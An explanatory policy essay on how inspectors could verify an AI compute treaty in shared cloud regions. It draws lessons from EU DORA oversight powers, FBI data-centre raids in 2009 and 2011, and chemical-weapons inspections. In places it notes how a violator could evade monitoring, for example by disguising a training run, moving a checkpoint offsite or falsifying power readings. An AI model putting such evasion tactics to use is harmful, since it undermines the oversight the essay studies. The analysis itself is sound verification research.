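Asking one question about the whole zone would reveal much less than testing each server. Inspectors would have to ask whether any single run had exceeded 10²⁴ operations. Asking only whether anyone was training would not help, because in a zone full of AI tenants somebody almost always is, lawfully. To produce a result, the barrier would need to link machines that work together, add up their operations over several weeks and use records of who owns each account. It would therefore have to take in more information than a server-by-server test, including bystanders' ownership records. If the result were yes, inspectors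 would still need a second question to find the tenant.

Daley argues more broadly that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Monitoring gives a state more assurance that its rival is complying, but it also exposes valuable information about the monitored state. The monitored state responds by restricting access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting it requires more intrusive monitoring. Better AI analysis speeds up the cycle because it helps inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same data.

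An information barrier addresses the first part of this argument well for some bystanders. A hospital that does no training loses almost nothing if inspectors learn only that its servers are not training. The barrier works less well for an AI company that trains lawfully, because a competitor learns something from each "yes" answer. That company would be better off if inspectors asked only the single question about the whole zone.

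Even with the barrier, a government must decide how much doubt to accept. Daley makes this point about zero-knowledge methods, and adds that no safeguard inside the agreement can limit what intelligence services infer from other sources. Opponents of the agreement could also cite the 48% detection rate for one disguise to challenge the barrier's answer and demand the raw recordings, just as opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that an explosion could be muffled in a large underground cavity. Releasing the recordings would remove the protection the barrier was meant to give other customers.

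Daley proposes that monitoring channels meet a standard he calls filterability. The inspected side should be able to check what a channel collected, kept and disclosed, and technical experts should test what leaks when someone repeats questions or combines the answers with other data. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that these results don't show the approach would work against a hostile state. He wants laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers and governments to begin joint tests before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a pace Daley considers too slow for AI.

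## What has happened when authorities entered shared facilities

No such joint tests appear to have begun, and no inspector is known to have entered a cloud region to check an AI agreement. But authorities have entered shared data centres for other reasons, and those cases give some idea of whether outsiders can do so without harming other tenants. The best-documented harm comes from two FBI raids in which agents removed servers. European financial supervisors have a less forceful right of entry, but have published little about how they use it.

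### Financial supervisors and cloud providers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. Because many of these firms depend on the same few cloud companies, the act lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical technology providers and oversee them directly. One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each provider.

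The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list has 19 companies. They include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre operators and telecommunications companies (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

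Articles 37 and 38 let the Lead Overseer demand documents, copy records, question the provider's representatives and ask for records of data traffic. Article 39 lets its officials enter any of the provider's business premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They must give reasonable notice except in an emergency or when notice would make the inspection ineffective. AWS, which refuses to let customers tour its data centres, must now by law admit these officials.

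A provider that refuses has at least 30 days before the overseer can fine it. The fine is at most 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. Losing customers would probably hurt more, since national authorities can require financial firms to end their contracts with a provider that opposes an inspection. This pressure may work on a provider that wants to keep its banking business, but it would do little to stop a tenant from sending a checkpoint out of the building, which takes 13 minutes.

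The overseer's powers are also weaker outside the EU. Article 36 allows an inspection there only if the provider consents and the relevant foreign authority does not object. Officials may then enter the premises and copy records, but the article doesn't let them seal anything. If they can't get in, the overseer has to work from the documents it already has. This article wouldn't work in an AI treaty between rivals, because the inspected state could block any inspection by objecting.

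DORA takes some account of a provider's customers outside the financial sector. Before the overseer adopts its yearly plan for a provider, the provider has 15 days to describe the likely effect on these customers and suggest ways of reducing the risk. Article 35 also requires the overseer to minimise disruption to them as far as possible. Both rules are mainly about keeping services running, and neither sets out what an official should do on seeing another customer's data.

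Article 30 comes closer to managed access. It covers contracts under which financial firms buy technology for critical or important functions. Each contract must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and must include a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels if other clients' rights are affected". The article doesn't define these alternatives, but an outside auditor's report or a demonstration on a test system might qualify. The clause works because a bank and its cloud provider both want to keep doing business. It applies only to contracts, and Article 39 has no matching exception to the Lead Overseer's inspections, which must cover all the relevant systems and data behind services to financial firms.

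Supervisors don't appear to have published an account of any on-site inspection of a large cloud provider under these powers, so there is no public evidence yet of how one affects the provider's other customers. ESMA mentioned "upcoming examination activities" in its announcement, and the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) expected to revise their guide to the oversight as they gained experience. PwC Legal (2026), summarising the authorities' annual report for 2025, lists the designations as part of that year's work on DORA. An inspection could have taken place since then without publicity, because the overseer sends its recommendations to the provider and the financial authorities, and Articles 35 to 40 require it to publish fines but not inspection reports.

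### Servers seized in Dallas and Virginia

On 2 April 2009, FBI agents investigating a fraud against AT&T and Verizon entered the Dallas premises of Core IP Networks, a colocation company, with a search warrant. Miller (2009), in *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*, reported that the agents appeared to have taken every server in the facility, which held equipment for about 50 businesses. The customers reportedly included telephone companies, and the raid affected services that locate emergency callers in some parts of the country.

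CIO's *When the FBI Raids a Data Center* reports that the warrant named a single cabinet, number 24.02.900, and that dozens of other businesses were in the same cabinet. It is therefore unclear how far the agents went beyond that cabinet.

One of the businesses was Liquid Motors, which managed stock lists for car dealers and was not a target of the investigation. Zetter (2009) reported in *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* that agents took all its servers and backup tapes. Liquid Motors had prepared for failures with duplicate servers and a generator that could run for 30 days, but the duplicates were in the same building. It asked a federal court to order the FBI to return the equipment, but the court refused. At a hearing held without the company, the agent who had led the raid said that other people might have used Liquid Motors' machines for the fraud. The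 FBI offered to copy the company's data onto blank tapes.

The agent's argument would apply equally to a shared cloud region, where a violator might hide part of a training run on a hospital's machines. The court accepted this kind of suspicion as a reason to keep the property of someone who had done nothing wrong.

James Aquilina, a former federal prosecutor, told CIO that investigators usually try to narrow a search with the hosting company's help. In Dallas, the hosting company was itself a suspect. Its owner had said that it had only a handful of telecommunications customers left, which may have made the judge less likely to limit the search.

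The FBI had good reason to distrust the company. *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) connects the later indictments to Matthew Simpson, Core IP's chief executive. According to Courthouse News, Simpson was convicted of fraud and destroying evidence and sentenced to 40 years in prison. Prosecutors said the conspirators had paid people, some of them homeless, to pose as directors and managers of shell companies. Checks on who owns a cloud account would have to detect such stand-ins. Simpson also admitted deleting email after hearing that agents had searched a co-conspirator's home and office, according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Simpson*. If cloud inspections followed the timetable for chemical challenge inspections, a dishonest provider could have five days to do the same. But Simpson's guilt doesn't show that the FBI needed to take Liquid Motors' servers.

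The second raid began at 1:15 a.m. on 21 June 2011 at a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss web host DigitalOne leased space. *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (Kopytoff, 2011) quotes DigitalOne's chief executive as saying that the FBI was interested in one client but took servers used by "tens of clients". He later said that the websites of 120 other companies were still down after 35 hours (Los Angeles Times, *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*, 2011). Both figures come from DigitalOne, and the FBI gave none. The number of people affected could be much higher, because most of DigitalOne's customers were hosting companies.

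No report suggests that DigitalOne was a suspect. Its chief executive said that the company had supplied the information needed to find the right servers, and guessed that the agents had mistaken a whole enclosure, a metal frame that holds many thin servers side by side, for one server. DigitalOne had no staff at the site to correct them, and it learned of the raid from the data-centre operator three hours after it began. The chief executive first thought that the agents had taken three enclosures. He later said it was one, with 16 servers, according to an update to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011).

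The same update shows how easily people can misjudge what authorities have taken from a shared building. The founder of Instapaper, a service for saving articles, initially wrote that the FBI had nearly all of the service's data. He then learned that the agents had taken his server but left behind the separate storage enclosure that held its two drives, so the FBI did not have the files on them.

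Pinboard, a bookmarking site, lost its main database server for about a day. Its founder wrote in *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011) that the server held the site's source code, a full copy of its database and archived web pages. He wrote this two days before the news about Instapaper's drives, so the FBI may have had less of Pinboard's data than he thought. The site was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days. It recovered much faster than Liquid Motors because it had an up-to-date copy on a server the agents hadn't taken. Copies spread across servers can therefore keep a bystander's service running, although they also make it harder to draw a perimeter.

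Investigators can sometimes obtain evidence without removing hardware. Dykstra (2013), in *Seizing Electronic Evidence from Cloud Computing Environments*, explains that US authorities can tell a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order. A provider can also copy a virtual machine while it is running. Dykstra warns that providers may be unable to stop customers from deleting data or shutting down machines. Working through the provider also depends on its honesty, and is less useful for AI tenants who rent whole servers whose memory the provider can't read.

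### Inspections of chemical plants

Chemical inspectors have far more experience of entering commercial sites without disrupting them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has carried out thousands of industry inspections since 1997. Most ordinary commercial plants get at least five days' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 24 hours. Inspectors usually ask the host's staff to take photographs and samples, and watch them do it.

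Confidentiality rules limit what inspectors may collect and whom they may tell, but companies still have to trust the OPCW to protect the information it keeps. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An AI inspectorate that held the placement records of several cloud regions would be at least as attractive a target.

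Routine inspections are good evidence that companies will accept regular visits under clear rules. They are weaker evidence of how an inspection for a suspected AI violation would go, because routine inspectors mostly check whether a state's declaration is true. A plant also tends to have one operator, which risks only its own secrets, while a cloud provider would be risking the secrets of 199 other tenants.

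Governments tested more confrontational visits while still negotiating the convention. They held trial inspections at chemical plants and military sites in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Britain practised challenge inspections at its own sensitive sites. Like the trial visits for the biological weapons protocol, these inspections had willing hosts and couldn't show how a violator would behave.

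No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The voting rules don't explain this, because a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would require a majority of its council to approve each inspection. States may fear that a request would cause a diplomatic dispute, or that an inspection would find nothing and appear to clear the suspect. Inspectors have therefore never used the detailed managed-access rules in Part X with a host accused of cheating.

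### How the cases compare with a suspected AI run

| Case | Notice | Purpose | Trust in the provider or host | What left the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA inspection | Reasonable notice, with exceptions | Check how the provider manages risk | Overseers expect cooperation | Copies of records, if officials need them |
| Core IP, 2009 | None reported | Collect evidence of fraud | The provider was a suspect | Apparently every server, and at least one customer's backup tapes |
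| DigitalOne, 2011 | None to the host | Investigate one client | The host was not a known suspect, but learned of the raid late | At least 16 servers, according to the host |
| Routine chemical inspection | At least five days for most commercial plants | Check a declaration | Inspectors expect cooperation but verify | Inspection records and occasionally samples |
| Chemical challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before inspectors land | Resolve a suspicion | Inspectors can't assume honesty | Nothing yet, as no state is known to have requested one |
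| Inspection of a suspected AI run | Hours or days in current proposals | Find a prohibited run or rule one out | Inspectors can't assume honesty | Depends on the treaty |

The bystanders in Dallas and Virginia lost service because agents took machines away. An AI treaty could remove most of that danger by forbidding inspectors to take or switch off any hardware that bystanders use. Inspectors would then have to gather evidence on site, and a provider under suspicion shouldn't copy the files alone. A reasonable compromise, drawn from chemical inspections, is for the provider's engineers to type the commands while inspectors choose the servers and watch every step. This works for reading chip identifiers or utilisation counters, unless the provider has tampered with them.

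DORA's yearly plan would also let a provider identify a region's hospital cages, shared storage and other sensitive areas, and agree with the future inspectors on how to treat them, before anyone makes an allegation. After an allegation, the two sides would have only a few days to negotiate, and every objection would look like an attempt to hide something.

Inspectors would also need to understand what they were looking at. DORA requires its examination teams to have expertise in information technology, and the enclosure in Virginia is a good argument for that rule. Such experts are expensive. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million.

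None of these cases shows how to do the hardest part of an AI inspection, which would have to protect other customers without trusting the provider. Financial supervisors and routine chemical inspectors can protect other interests because they expect the host to cooperate. In Dallas, the FBI distrusted the provider and took other customers' machines along with the suspect's. Chemical challenge inspections were meant to protect a host's unrelated secrets even when inspectors distrusted the host, but nobody has tried one against a real suspect.

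### Automatic triggers for inspections nobody requests

An AI treaty could have good rules for entering shared facilities and still fail because no government wants to accuse the violator. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. Their article gives no case data for this claim, but the claim fits the record of chemical weapons inspections.

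One proposal would create a new international organisation to continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. On-site visits would take place on a routine schedule, at a state's request or in response to anomalies in these data. An unusual pattern of computation could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another.

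A database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015 shows that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check each other. This supports the idea that a permanent organisation can run continuous monitoring, but none of those treaties dealt with AI computing. Two-country treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. If the United States and China followed that pattern, engineers from a rival government would inspect facilities that other customers share. The chemical-weapons inspection rules would exclude those engineers from the team.

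Automatic triggers would have to be very accurate. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power meter raised three false alarms in 2,000 day-long cases with no large training run. If an agency watched 1,000 halls every day, and the meter did equally well in all of them, it could expect up to

1,000 × 365 × 3 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 550 false alarms a year.

MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. In a commercial region, lawful training would set off further alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

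An alarm could instead require the provider to preserve its records and explain the reading, perhaps with a utilisation log. Inspectors would visit only if the explanation failed. They would then enter the halls of far fewer bystanders, but a dishonest provider would get a warning. It might also avoid setting off the alarm by falsifying its power readings or ceasing to volunteer data. An automatic trigger would spare governments the embarrassment of accusing a powerful rival, but the agency would still need some readings that the rival doesn't control.
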